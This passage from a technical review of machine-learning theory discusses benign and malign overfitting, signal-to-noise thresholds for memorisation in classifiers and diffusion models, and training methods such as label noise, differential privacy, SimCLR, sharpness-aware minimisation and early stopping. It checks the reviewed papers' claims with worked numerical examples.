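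Learning from the noise patches is still memorisation. Noise patches are symmetric around zero, so with unlimited training data ξ̄ would vanish, and so would the learning term for the noise patch. The network learns only the chance offset from zero of its n training vectors, which does not help it denoise a new example. It also could not learn the right rule, because it gives the same output for an input and its negative, whereas the best prediction of δ for a Gaussian patch is proportional to the input and so changes sign with it.

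The theorem assumes that d exceeds n⁷m⁵ up to logarithmic factors, the diffusion network has bounded width, and each noise level has its own network. Han and colleagues ran their simulation with d = 1,000, n = 30 and m = 20, for which n⁷m⁵ is about 7 × 10¹⁶.

At n·SNR² = 0.75, the classifier in the simulation fitted every training label, mostly through noise, and its test accuracy was about 50%. At 6.75, it learned mostly signal and made no training or test errors. Of the five values tested, 3 was the only one at which it learned signal and noise to a similar extent. This is close to the crossover expected from the growth rates. Signal and noise grow at equal rates at n·SNR² = 2, because each signal vector appears in only half of the examples, but the noise vectors are longer and so start ahead, which moves the crossover to about 2.7. The diffusion network learned both signal and noise at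 all five values.

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 images of the digits 0 and 1, each joined to a patch of Gaussian noise of the same size. When the digit was scaled to a tenth of its strength, the classifier relied on the noise and its test accuracy was near 50%. When the digit was at half strength, the classifier relied on it and was almost always right. The diffusion network learned both patches in both cases. These experiments compare inner products and include some denoised images, but do not test whether the diffusion network generates copies of its training images.

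### Why training loss and test loss conflict

A diffusion model that reaches the lowest possible training loss generates only copies of its training items. It predicts the noise δ in an input from an average over all the training items, with weights that fall off exponentially with squared distance from the input. When little noise remains, the nearest item gets nearly all the weight, so removing the predicted noise leads to that item. For this reason, Marion and Wu (2026) conclude in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that benign overfitting cannot explain why diffusion models produce new images.

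In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove that any network can be close to both the best predictions for the training set, which copy its items, and the best predictions for the true distribution only if these two optima are close to each other. The training gap is the squared distance between the network's predictions and the copying optimum on noised training items. The test gap is the distance to the optimum for the true distribution on new items. The expected sum of the gaps is at least half the relative Fisher information between the noised training set and the noised distribution, which measures how far apart the two optima are. For smooth data distributions, this relative Fisher information grows without limit as the added noise shrinks to zero.

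They also bound the number of examples needed to make both gaps small. With a standard weighting of the noise levels, n must be at least

(8σ√d)^(−d′/2),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of added noise used in training and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The bound grows exponentially with d′, and Farghly and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is absent in most practical settings. With its actual constants, the bound doesn't reach those settings. Popular implementations stop at diffusion times of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, which makes σ about 0.045 or 0.0045. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 coordinates, 8σ√d is then about 20 or 2, and the bound asks for less than one example. At a time of 10⁻⁷ and d′ = 20, it would ask for ten million.

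The evidence for practical settings therefore comes from their experiments and their simpler model, a linear network trained on Gaussian data at a single noise level, with d larger than n. In linear regression, the training data do not constrain the solution in the d − n directions they do not span, and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight there. In a diffusion model, the added noise fills these directions and the noised training inputs contain nothing else there, so the training loss has a unique minimum, which treats everything in those directions as noise.

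New data vary in the spare directions, where the training data do not, and this causes a large error. Suppose the data have variance 1 in every direction and the added noise has variance 0.01. The best linear rule for the score (the predicted noise, rescaled) multiplies the input by about −1, but the rule fitted to the training set multiplies it by −100 in the spare directions. As the network becomes wider, its test loss first falls and then rises towards that of the fitted rule.

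Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets, a standard type of image network, on part of CIFAR-10 until the loss converged. As the networks grew, the generated images were first poor, then novel, then copies of training images. When they stopped training early, the test error no longer increased with network size. Sharing one network across noise levels, as most practical models do, also limits the error, and in the linear model it acts like a penalty on large weights.

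### From benign to malign overfitting

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) connects this result to ordinary regression through K, the number of noise draws per training item. With K = 1, each item has one noisy version and one target, as in regression. In practice, training draws new noise on every pass through the data, so K is the number of passes, about 2,000 for a standard CIFAR-10 model.

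Their network has m neurons with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The data are Gaussian, and n, d and m grow in proportion. As m increases, the test loss falls until m is about n, rises to a peak at m = nK, and then falls to a plateau. At the peak, the network has just enough adjustable weights, m·d, to match the nK·d numbers it has to predict.

For K = 1, the plateau is lower than the minimum before the peak, so overfitting is benign. Raising K lowers the test loss to the left of the peak but raises it to the right, and this is already visible at K = 2. As K grows, the peak moves to impractically large networks. For 50,000 images and 2,000 passes, it would be at 100 million neurons. At practical sizes, the test loss therefore only falls and then rises, which is the U-shape that Farghly and colleagues found with unlimited noise draws. The papers disagree about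 whether a second descent can occur at all, but agree about models trained in the usual way.

The mechanism behind benign overfitting still operates in diffusion models, but it leads them to the wrong target. A wide network that has fitted K noisy versions of each item also predicts the added noise well in new noisy versions of the same items, so it comes close to the copying optimum. Beyond the peak, the variance of its predictions across training sets decreases, as in regression, but the bias (the distance between the average prediction and the correct one) starts growing when m is about n and stays large. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting.

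Their U-Nets, trained on small greyscale photographs of faces from CelebA, behaved similarly. The peak was roughly where the number of parameters equalled nK·d, or about 17 million for 2,048 images and K = 8. With early stopping, the peak disappeared and the test loss decreased steadily with network size.

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, with new noise at each step, and found that the time before copying began was proportional to the number of training images. Larger networks began copying sooner but produced better images beforehand. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big models avoid copying because training ends before it starts. They also found a different kind of double descent, in which the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training. This happened with both training and test images as the reference.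 They have no explanation for it, and it did not appear on ImageNet, a larger photo collection.

### Overfitting without copying

A diffusion model can reach a small training loss without copying its training examples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) studies training in the kernel regime, with n proportional to d. Up to a training time of order d, the model learns the covariance of the data, and its test loss reaches a minimum. When the training time is a higher power of d, the training loss falls to zero, but the model has lost the covariance and its predictions on new inputs are those for pure noise. The model reaches the copying optimum only when the training time exceeds any power of d, and its test loss is then twice as high as in the middle phase.

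In that middle phase, the model fits the training set through narrow bumps around each training item. These bumps do not cause copying, because a generation run starts from random noise and stays nearly orthogonal to every training item. Its overlap with each item is around 1/√d of the squared length, so it never enters a bump. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that, for training times up to d^(1+c) with c < 1/6, the generated samples are approximately Gaussian and not copies. They agree with Farghly and colleagues that this overfitting is not benign, since the test loss is large, but they distinguish it from memorisation. Their model can generate only Gaussian data, so it does not explain how real networks produce realistic images.

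### A conditional model and another SNR

None of the 2026 analyses above contains a shared feature or a signal-to-noise ratio. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines a different kind of SNR for models that generate an item from a condition, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. It assumes that each training item has its own condition. The SNR is the variance in the item that the condition explains, divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. An SNR of 16 means that the condition explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. The unexplained part is content that the model should generate, not noise to ignore.

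Applying this formula to the mixture model x = yμ + ξ, with the label as the condition, gives ‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d), the square of the SNR defined for classifiers. But Kim and Lee's assumption rules out class labels, because many items share each label. Their examples have values of 4, 16 and 64, whereas the classifier theory usually works with ratios far below one.

A higher SNR helps a classifier to avoid memorising, but in Kim and Lee's model it lowers the training loss and makes copying begin at smaller widths. Since each training condition has only one item, a training loss of zero means reproducing that item. For a condition that is a noisy version of the whole item, with n and the width both large, the training loss is approximately

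α²ρv/(β² + α²ρv), where v = 1/(1 + SNR).

Here v is the unexplained variance, and ρ is the share of the training set that the network has not fitted. This share falls from 1 towards 0 as the network becomes wider relative to n, and does not depend on the condition. The table uses β² = 0.02, the low noise level in the paper's main example.

| SNR (Kim and Lee) | Unexplained variance v | Training loss, ρ = 1 | Training loss, ρ = 0.1 |
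|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.059 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The column for ρ = 1 gives the loss of the best possible denoiser, which has not overfitted. Part of the effect is therefore unrelated to overfitting. If the condition nearly determines the item, any good output is close to the training item. When the condition instead reveals some directions exactly and others not at all, the loss relative to the best denoiser does not depend on SNR. Kim and Lee acknowledge this, but use the absolute loss because the usual definitions of copying compare whole images.

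Kim and Lee find that test loss on new conditions peaks near m = n at high SNR and then falls, as in regression. Their peak remains even though they assume unlimited noise draws, which make Urfin and colleagues' peak disappear. It remains because training adds noise to the item but not to its condition, so predicting the average item from the condition is still much like ordinary regression. Wider networks predict that average better, but their samples for a given condition become nearly identical, which Kim and Lee call "malign generalization".

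They confirmed both effects with U-Nets trained on 32,768 CelebA faces. Copying began at smaller widths when the condition was an 8 × 8 version of the photograph than when it was 4 × 4 or 2 × 2. The networks copied almost only when given training conditions. For new conditions, fewer than 0.2% of samples were copies in every setting except the widest network with 2 × 2 conditions, where 1.9% were. At that resolution, a new condition can easily resemble one from the training set.

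## Training methods that move the threshold

The thresholds so far apply to plain gradient descent. Other training procedures can learn the signal where plain gradient descent memorises noise. The two-patch model allows large improvements because its signal patch contains no noise. A program that searched for a patch repeated across examples, up to its sign, would find μ from two examples, however weak the signal. The mixture model allows less improvement, because noise is added to the signal and no method can achieve an error much lower than one governed by n·d·SNR⁴.

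### Flipping labels at random during training

Label-noise gradient descent flips each training label with a small probability p at every step, drawing new flips each time. A network can memorise the wrong labels in earlier sections because they stay wrong throughout training, but these flips last for only one step. Huang and colleagues analyse the method for the two-patch network with activation max(0, z)².

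Early in training, the noise coefficients ρ outgrow the signal coefficient γ if SNR is below about 1/√n, just as in plain gradient descent. The label flips matter once the network has begun to fit its examples. Let s be an example's margin, the output times the true label, and let p be the probability that a step uses the flipped label. A step with the correct label raises s with a push of 1/(1 + eˢ), and a step with the flipped label lowers it with a push of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = 5 the upward push is 0.007 and the downward push is 0.993, so with p = 0.1 the margin falls on average, even though flips are rare. The two pushes balance on average at s = log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 for p = 0.1. The noise coefficients therefore level off at a constant.

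The same pushes drive the signal coefficient γ, which keeps growing because the randomness of the flips prevents the pushes from averaging exactly zero. With the squared activation, each push multiplies a noise coefficient by a factor near one, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. The noise coefficients can therefore stay level only if the pushes average slightly more than zero. The signal coefficient adds up the pushes from about n/2 examples at once, so their random parts largely cancel and the small positive average accumulates.

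Huang and colleagues prove that when n·SNR² is below order 1, plain gradient descent reaches any target training loss but misclassifies at least 24% of new inputs. Label-noise gradient descent keeps the training loss at constant order, but its test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²). It needs about 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps in comparable settings. By the rough argument above, very weak signals may take longer still, because the average push shrinks with the step size, whereas the proof gives the signal a constant growth rate. The number of steps also depends on ‖μ‖, which a practitioner does not know.

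In a simulation with n = 200, d = 2,000 and p = 0.1, plain gradient descent drove the training loss close to zero by memorising. With random label flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily over 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. Label-noise training gave higher test accuracy at every noise level, by a margin that grew with the added image noise.

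### Noise added to the gradients

A training procedure is differentially private if replacing one training example hardly changes the distribution of trained networks. The parameter ε, which here measures privacy and not training loss, limits the change in any outcome's probability to a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The usual method adds Gaussian noise to every gradient, and people generally expect this to reduce accuracy.

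*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* proves that DP-GD can improve accuracy on two-patch data. The activation is a power function with exponent q ≥ 3 up to a small threshold κ, and linear with slope 1 above it. The injected noise accumulates in the weights as a random walk, which eventually lifts some neuron's response to the signal above κ. From then on, γ grows as it would in a ReLU network and reaches order 1 if n·SNR² is large enough. Plain gradient descent starts from small weights, so the response to the signal stays in the power part, and learning the signal requires n·SNR^q of order 1.

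Private training therefore has a lower test error than plain gradient descent when SNR is between about n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/q), which is 0.03 to 0.1 for n = 1,000 and q = 3. In this range, the theorems give a test error of at most 1% for private training and at least 11% for plain gradient descent. In simulations with n = 1,000, d = 2,000 and ‖μ‖ = 1, both methods had almost perfect accuracy at σ_p = 0.1. At σ_p = 0.5, private training reached 95% accuracy and plain gradient descent 75%.

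Several conditions limit what this gain means in practice. The theorem sets the size of the injected noise and the stopping time from ‖μ‖ and σ_p, and needs κ to be below about SNR/m. Its privacy parameter is of order m³/(n·SNR²)², so the privacy guarantee is weak unless n·SNR² is well above m^(3/2). For the simulation at σ_p = 0.5, the paper's privacy formula gives an ε of at least 0.15 per step, or 15 after a hundred steps. The lift above κ also does not depend on privacy. Larger random starting weights should also produce it, but the theorem for plain gradient descent requires small ones.

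Ding and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the activation max(0, z)^q, which has no linear part. The injected noise, like random starting weights, makes the response to the noise patch larger than the response to the signal patch by a factor of 1/SNR, and with this activation that advantage persists. Up to logarithmic factors, private training learns the signal if n·SNR^q and n·ε·SNR are both at least of order 1. It memorises if 1/(n·SNR^q) and ε/SNR are both at least of order 1.

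Ding and colleagues conclude that private training needs a higher SNR, which their simulations support but their theorem does not quite establish. The theorem assumes ε ≥ 1/√n, and the condition on n·ε·SNR then follows from the one on n·SNR^q. In the simulations at SNR = 0.6, the network learned mainly signal with ε = 5 and ε = 1, as it did without privacy, but at ε = 0.2 the noise coefficients no longer stayed below the signal. Raising SNR to 3 restored signal learning. At SNR = 0.2, the network memorised at all three privacy levels.

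### Pre-training without labels

SimCLR pre-trains an image network without labels. It makes altered versions of each image and trains the network to give similar outputs for versions of the same image and dissimilar outputs for different images. *Understanding the Benefits of SimCLR Pre-Training in Two-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Cao, 2024) studies this method on two-patch data, with pre-training on n₀ unlabelled examples followed by ordinary training on n labelled ones, and an activation exponent q above 2.

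With that activation, the race between signal and noise depends partly on the starting weights. If a₀ and b₀ are a neuron's initial responses to the signal and noise patches, the noise takes

n · SNR² · (a₀/b₀)^(q−2)

times as long as the signal to reach order 1. Random weights have a₀/b₀ of about SNR, which gives n·SNR^q. Pre-training raises a₀/b₀, so that far fewer labelled examples are enough.

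While the weights are small, each pre-training step multiplies every neuron's weight vector by nearly the same matrix, so repeated steps stretch the vector most along the matrix's leading eigenvector, as in the power method. Paired versions of an example share their signal but not their noise, so the contributions along μ add up while the rest mostly cancel. Zhang and Cao prove that every other eigenvalue is smaller than the leading one by a factor of order SNR·√n₀, up to logarithms. The leading eigenvector is therefore almost parallel to μ when n₀·SNR² is large.

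When SNR = 0.05 and q = 3, training from scratch needs 8,000 labelled examples. With pre-training, it needs about 400 unlabelled examples and a number of labelled ones that grows only logarithmically. With 40 labels, n·SNR² is 0.1, so pre-training has to raise a₀/b₀ from 0.05 to more than 10.

The proof assumes an ideal alteration, which replaces the noise patch with a fresh one and keeps the signal. Making this alteration requires knowing the label or which part of the input is noise. Cropped or recoloured versions of a photograph keep much of the same background, so they share noise as well as signal. The theorem also needs d above n₀⁴, or about 26 billion for 400 unlabelled examples. In a simulation with d = 400, Zhang and Cao found that pre-training on 250 unlabelled examples before training on 40 labelled ones gave a much lower test loss than training on the 40 alone. The same happened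 with noisy handwritten digits.

### A linear classifier on the same data

The simulations of random flips, private training and pre-training all use an activation that is flatter than ReLU near zero, which favours the longer patch. The averaging classifier does not have this bias. On two-patch data its error is about Φ(−√(n·d·SNR⁴)), because the signal patch adds no noise. The table applies this formula to the settings of the three simulations.

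| Simulation | n | d | SNR | n·SNR² | n·d·SNR⁴ | Error of the averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 200 | 2,000 | 0.089 | 1.6 | 26 | about 2 in 10 million |
| Private training, σ_p = 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.045 | 2 | 8 | 0.2% |
| SimCLR, labelled examples only | 40 | 400 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 62 | practically none |

All three data sets are easy for averaging, the simplest linear method, without any special training. On the second, averaging should make far fewer mistakes than the privately trained network, which misclassified 5%. Plain gradient descent is therefore a weak baseline in these simulations, and much of the improvement over it comes from undoing a disadvantage that the activation created.

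Huang and colleagues' theorem covers harder cases than their simulation. The theorem's upper and lower limits on the initialisation scale σ₀ are compatible only if d exceeds order n⁴ and ‖μ‖ is below order σ_p·d^(1/8)/n. For signals that weak, n·d·SNR⁴ is far below one, and an ordinary ReLU network or linear classifier would also fail. The VGG-16 experiment also avoids the problem, since VGG-16 uses ReLU.

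### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low training loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance τ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares SAM with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. The paper's network uses ReLU, so the SGD baseline has the same n·d·SNR⁴ threshold as a linear classifier.

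Suppose a neuron responds to the noise patch of a training example from its own class. Moving uphill subtracts a multiple of that noise vector from the neuron's weights, which makes the response negative for a suitable τ. ReLU then has slope zero, so the gradient at the shifted weights has no component along this noise vector and ρ does not grow. The response to the signal patch shifts by only about B·SNR² times as much, where B is the batch size, so the neuron still responds to the signal. Over this stage γ reaches order 1 while every ρ stays bounded by a constant.

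Training then switches to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which fits the remaining labels, including flipped ones. In the plain ReLU network, γ is only of order n·SNR², so the stored noise can outweigh it on new inputs. After SAM, γ is large enough to prevent this.

For two patches and n = 100, plain training needs a signal length of about 10σ_p at d = 1,000,000 and about 32σ_p at d = 100,000,000. With SAM, a length of order σ_p is enough, up to logarithmic factors. This improvement depends on the signal patch being noise-free.

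The theorem sets the SAM radius τ from σ_p√d, the width and the batch size, and the length of the SAM stage depends on ‖μ‖. In practice, people would tune both on held-out data, and each SAM step takes two gradient computations. Chen and colleagues measured test error for n = 20 over dimensions from 1,000 to 20,000 and signal lengths from 0 to 10, with τ = 0.03 throughout, and report agreement with the theory. These experiments used no flipped labels, so they do not test the claim that SAM remains accurate when the network must also fit wrong labels.

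### Parameters from a related task

A network can also start from weights trained on another task. In *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider two tasks with two-patch data. The first has N₁ examples, signal u + v₁ and noise strength σ₁, and the second has N₂ examples, signal u + v₂ and noise strength σ₂. The tasks share only u. After training a ReLU network on the first task, they copy a fraction α of its neurons into a new network, initialise the rest randomly, and train on the second task.

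Up to a constant, the exponent of the test error on the second task changes from N₂‖u + v₂‖⁴/(σ₂⁴d) to

(α²N₁²‖u‖⁴/σ₁⁴ + N₂²‖u + v₂‖⁴/σ₂⁴) / (α²N₁d·σ₂²/σ₁² + N₂d).

The copied neurons have a coefficient γ along u, which adds the first term in the numerator. They also keep the ρ coefficients for N₁ noise vectors from the first task. These produce random responses to new inputs and add the first term in the denominator. Copying therefore helps only if the shared signal outweighs this noise.

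With N₁ = 1,000, N₂ = 100, α = 0.5, d = 1,000,000, σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and ‖u + v₂‖ = 10, the exponent is 1 without transfer. It rises to 7.4 if the whole signal is shared and falls to 0.29 if none is. Transfer breaks even at ‖u‖ = 5.6, where u accounts for about a third of the signal's squared length. Below that, transfer lowers the exponent, and when nothing is shared, a larger first training set lowers it further.

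In simulations, Yuan and colleagues found that transfer lowered test accuracy when ‖u‖ was zero and helped as ‖u‖ grew. They also trained image networks to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, with the other classes as the first task. A 34-layer network reached 90.8% from scratch and 94.2% to 97.2% with transferred parameters, and the gain increased with the number of classes in the first task. The transferred networks also had two to four times as much additional labelled data, so the gain reflects the extra data as well as the method. Nobody can measure ‖u‖ for real tasks beforehand, so the formula can explain harmful transfer only after the fact.

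### Stopping before every label fits

All of these methods change what the network learns during training. Early stopping instead uses plain gradient descent and stops before it has fitted every label. This cannot help the network with q above 2 when it memorises, because the test loss stays high at every step. It can help a linear classifier when the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others.

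Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied data whose labels follow a logistic model. They showed that early-stopped gradient descent reaches a small excess error with a number of examples polynomial in the problem's parameters, while any classifier that fits all its training labels needs exponentially many. They also bounded the distance between the early-stopped weights and those obtained with an explicit penalty on squared weights.

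Buna and colleagues extend the comparison to the mixture model with flipped labels. They stop training at the first step where the weight vector is at least four times as long as w* = Σ⁻¹μ, the weights of the best classifier. Gradient descent from zero moves fastest along the strong directions of the data. The weak directions, where an interpolating classifier stores much of its noise, contribute only later.

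For a cutoff η on the noise variance, their bound on the excess error is roughly η + r(η)/n, where

r(η) = λ₁/(λ₁ + η) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + η)

is a soft count of the directions with variance above η. A lower cutoff brings in more directions and therefore more noise. If λₖ = k^(−2a) with a above 1/2, r(η) grows like η^(−1/(2a)), and the two terms balance at η = n^(−2a/(2a+1)). For a = 1 the excess error falls like n^(−2/3). For variances that decay exponentially it falls like (log n)/n. Buna and colleagues prove that, for the least favourable μ, no classifier of any kind improves on these rates by more than a constant factor.

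The excess error of interpolating linear classifiers is at least of order n/d, so if d is about n·log n, reaching 5% excess error requires at least e²⁰ (about 485 million) examples, ignoring constants. Early stopping with a = 1 requires about 90. This gap depends on d growing only slightly faster than n. If d grows like n², the lower bound is 1/n and no longer rules out accurate interpolation. Early stopping also has no guarantee when the noise is equally strong in every direction and d exceeds n, because r(η) is then of order d for any small η.

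In a simulation with n = 972, d = 3,888 and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error fell during training and then rose as the classifier approached interpolation. The errors at the theoretical stopping time followed the predicted rates as n varied. But that stopping time depends on the length of w*, which is unknown outside a simulation, and Buna and colleagues describe it as an existence result. Stopping rules that use only the data have guarantees for least-squares regression, but extending those guarantees to classification with wrong labels is harder, partly because training lowers the logistic loss while the goal is a low error rate. A practitioner can use the error on held-out examples to decide when to stop, but the proof does not cover that rule.

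## Whether a single ratio is enough

In the two-patch and mixture models, the noise in one example carries no information about any other example, so memorising it can be harmless or harmful but never useful. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that theorems predict networks will generalise badly when noise is strong, but large networks rarely do, and that experiments have found memorised examples that improve test accuracy.

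The first objection is weak on its own, because ordinary image sets have far more examples than the theorems allow for their dimension, and their signal may be strong enough. The second is harder to answer, because no value of SNR makes one example's noise useful for classifying another.

### Measuring what a memorised example contributes

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proposes that memorisation is useful because the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare cases. Suppose a class contains many subtypes and the training set has only one example of some of them. A network can learn such a subtype only by memorising that example. It cannot distinguish the example from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both.

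Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this idea on image classifiers. Their memorisation score for a training example is the probability that a network trained on the full set predicts the example's label, minus the same probability for a network trained without that example. They define the example's influence on a test image as the same difference, but for the probability of predicting the test image's label.

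Measuring these scores to a standard error of 0.1 by leaving out one example at a time would take about five million training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training set. For any CIFAR-100 example, they could compare about 2,800 networks trained on it with about 1,200 that were not.

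The memorisation score differs from the noise coefficient ρ. In the two-patch model without flipped labels, a network trained without an example classifies it as well as any new input, so the average score equals the test error. A ReLU network can therefore fit its training set mainly through noise and still have scores near zero. Influence is more informative. In the same model, adding one training example shifts the output on a new input by about 1/√n of that output's random spread. With 50,000 examples, this changes the probability of a correct answer by well under one percentage point.

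Feldman and Zhang found much larger influences. They looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
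| Test images influenced by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100 lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. The memorised images therefore helped almost only with a few similar test images.

On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The benefit of memorisation is therefore modest, and near-duplicate photographs explain some of it. When a training image had an influence above 0.4 on a test image, the two were almost always duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects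 from different sets of photographs.

### Later tests of useful memorisation

Similar removal experiments on text gave the same result. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than random removal did on sentiment, topic and sentence-inference tasks. On ImageNet, however, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that removing the examples with the lowest self-influence hurt more than removing those with the highest. It estimated self-influence from gradients instead of retraining, and compared the two extremes with each other instead of with random removal. Both results can therefore hold, but typical examples clearly matter too.

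Removing an example also removes whatever ordinary features it contains. Becker, Konrad and colleagues avoid this problem in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) by keeping all the data and suppressing memorisation during training. They give each training image a second, random label and train an extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal representation. Since the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can predict it only if the representation identifies individual images. On ImageNet the layer reached about 70% accuracy, even though the rest of the network had trained only on the true labels.

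They then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. This raised ImageNet test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels in every pass through the data, so it came from suppressing memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged in both architectures they tried.

Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. The penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large share of the images. In a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, networks trained with the penalty could no longer predict the rare classes correctly. But when they flipped some labels, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially, as the two-patch theory suggests.

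When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer, memorisation increased in several earlier layers. When they applied it to every layer, memorisation fell in all of them, but test accuracy did not improve. They suggest that early layers may need some image-specific detail even when the network does not use it to memorise.

### Noise whose shape depends on the class

Xu and Chen explain useful memorisation by changing one assumption of the two-patch model. Each of their K classes has its own signal vector u_k, and the signals are perpendicular. The noise patch still has mean zero and is perpendicular to every signal, but its covariance matrix Σ_k now depends on the class. For example, handwritten sevens might vary mostly in slant and zeros mostly in width.

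A linear classifier cannot use this kind of noise, because a noise patch and its negative are equally likely, but a ReLU network can, as with XOR data. Some of a class's neurons store noise vectors that point one way along the class's strong directions, and others store vectors that point the opposite way. A new input that varies strongly along those directions then activates the neurons of its own class more than those of other classes.

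A short calculation gives the two quantities in the theorem. Let n_k be the number of training examples in class k, and let V(k, j) be the average squared inner product between a noise vector from class k and an independent one from class j, which equals the trace of Σ_kΣ_j. The neurons of class k store n_k copies of the signal and n_k noise vectors. On a new input from class k, the signal therefore contributes a response proportional to n_k‖u_k‖². The noise stored for class k contributes a response with squared size about n_k·V(k, k), and the noise stored for class j contributes one with squared size about n_j·V(k, j).

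Comparing the first two contributions with the third gives

signal-to-noise ratio = n_k²‖u_k‖⁴/(n_j·V(k, j)),

noise correlation ratio Γ(k, j) = n_k·V(k, k)/(n_j·V(k, j)).

This signal-to-noise ratio already includes the number of examples, unlike ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d). Xu and Chen prove that gradient descent reaches any target training loss, and that the test error then depends on the two ratios:

- If the signal-to-noise ratio is above a constant for every other class j, the error on class k is at most the sum over j of exp(−c × signal-to-noise ratio).
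- If Γ is above a constant for every other class j, the error on atypical inputs of class k is at most the sum over j of exp(−c·L²·Γ).
- If both ratios are below a constant for some other class, the error on class k is at least a positive constant.

L measures how atypical an input is. An input is atypical if its noise patch excites the neurons of its own class by at least about L standard deviations. This definition depends on the trained network and selects inputs whose noise already resembles what the network stored for the correct class. It excludes images that are unusual in a way no training image shared, so the second statement does not cover every rare case.

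### The earlier threshold as a special case

If all classes have the same noise, with variance σ_p² in every direction, then V(k, j) is about σ_p⁴d for every pair of classes. With K classes of equal size, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes n‖u‖⁴/(Kσ_p⁴d), which equals n·d·SNR⁴/K. For two classes, this is half the quantity that decides the outcome in Kou and colleagues' analysis. Γ equals 1 for any n, d and σ_p, so the noise contains no information about the class.

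The match depends on two details. The harmful case follows only if the constant in the third statement is at least 1, and the theorem does not specify that constant. Xu and Chen also keep the length of u_k at constant order. With unit-variance noise and d above n², n‖u‖⁴/d is then below order 1/n, so the signal-to-noise ratio can never be large. Recovering the benign case requires letting the signal grow with d or the noise shrink.

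To see how much class-specific structure is needed, suppose d = 10,000 and the classes are equal in size. Each class has 100 directions of its own in which its noise has variance λ, and its noise has variance 1 in all other directions. The last column uses the theorem's condition that tr(Σ_k) exceed a constant times n·√V(k, k), ignoring the constant and logarithms.

| λ | Share of squared noise length in the class's own directions | Γ | Largest n allowed |
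|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.7 | 77 |
| 30 | 23% | 6.3 | 41 |
| 100 | 50% | 34 | 20 |

More informative noise also has a lower effective dimension, so the theorem allows fewer examples. The theorem also requires a width of at least ten times n, far more than the theorem of Kou and colleagues requires.

When the classes are equal in size, n cancels from Γ, so more data strengthens the signal route but does not change the bound for atypical inputs. If the other class has ten times as many examples, Γ in the third row falls from 6.3 to 0.63. The neurons of the larger class have then stored so much noise that they respond to atypical members of the smaller class as strongly as the smaller class's own neurons do. Xu and Chen connect this prediction to a 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues, who lowered the error on a minority group by discarding part of the majority.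 But the theorem shows only that an upper bound on the error increases, and Xu and Chen's experiments on synthetic data all use classes of equal size, so they do not test the prediction.

### Experiments with class-specific noise

Xu and Chen trained a network with 100 neurons on five classes of 100 examples each, with d = 1,000. They varied the signal length from 0.001 to 3.8 and Γ from 1 to 1,400. Accuracy rose with both. At high Γ it was nearly perfect even when the signal was close to zero, for both Gaussian and uniform noise. With Γ fixed at 1.2, accuracy improved as they increased the class size from 10 to 200. With a signal length of one millionth, it stayed about the same, as expected if Γ alone matters.

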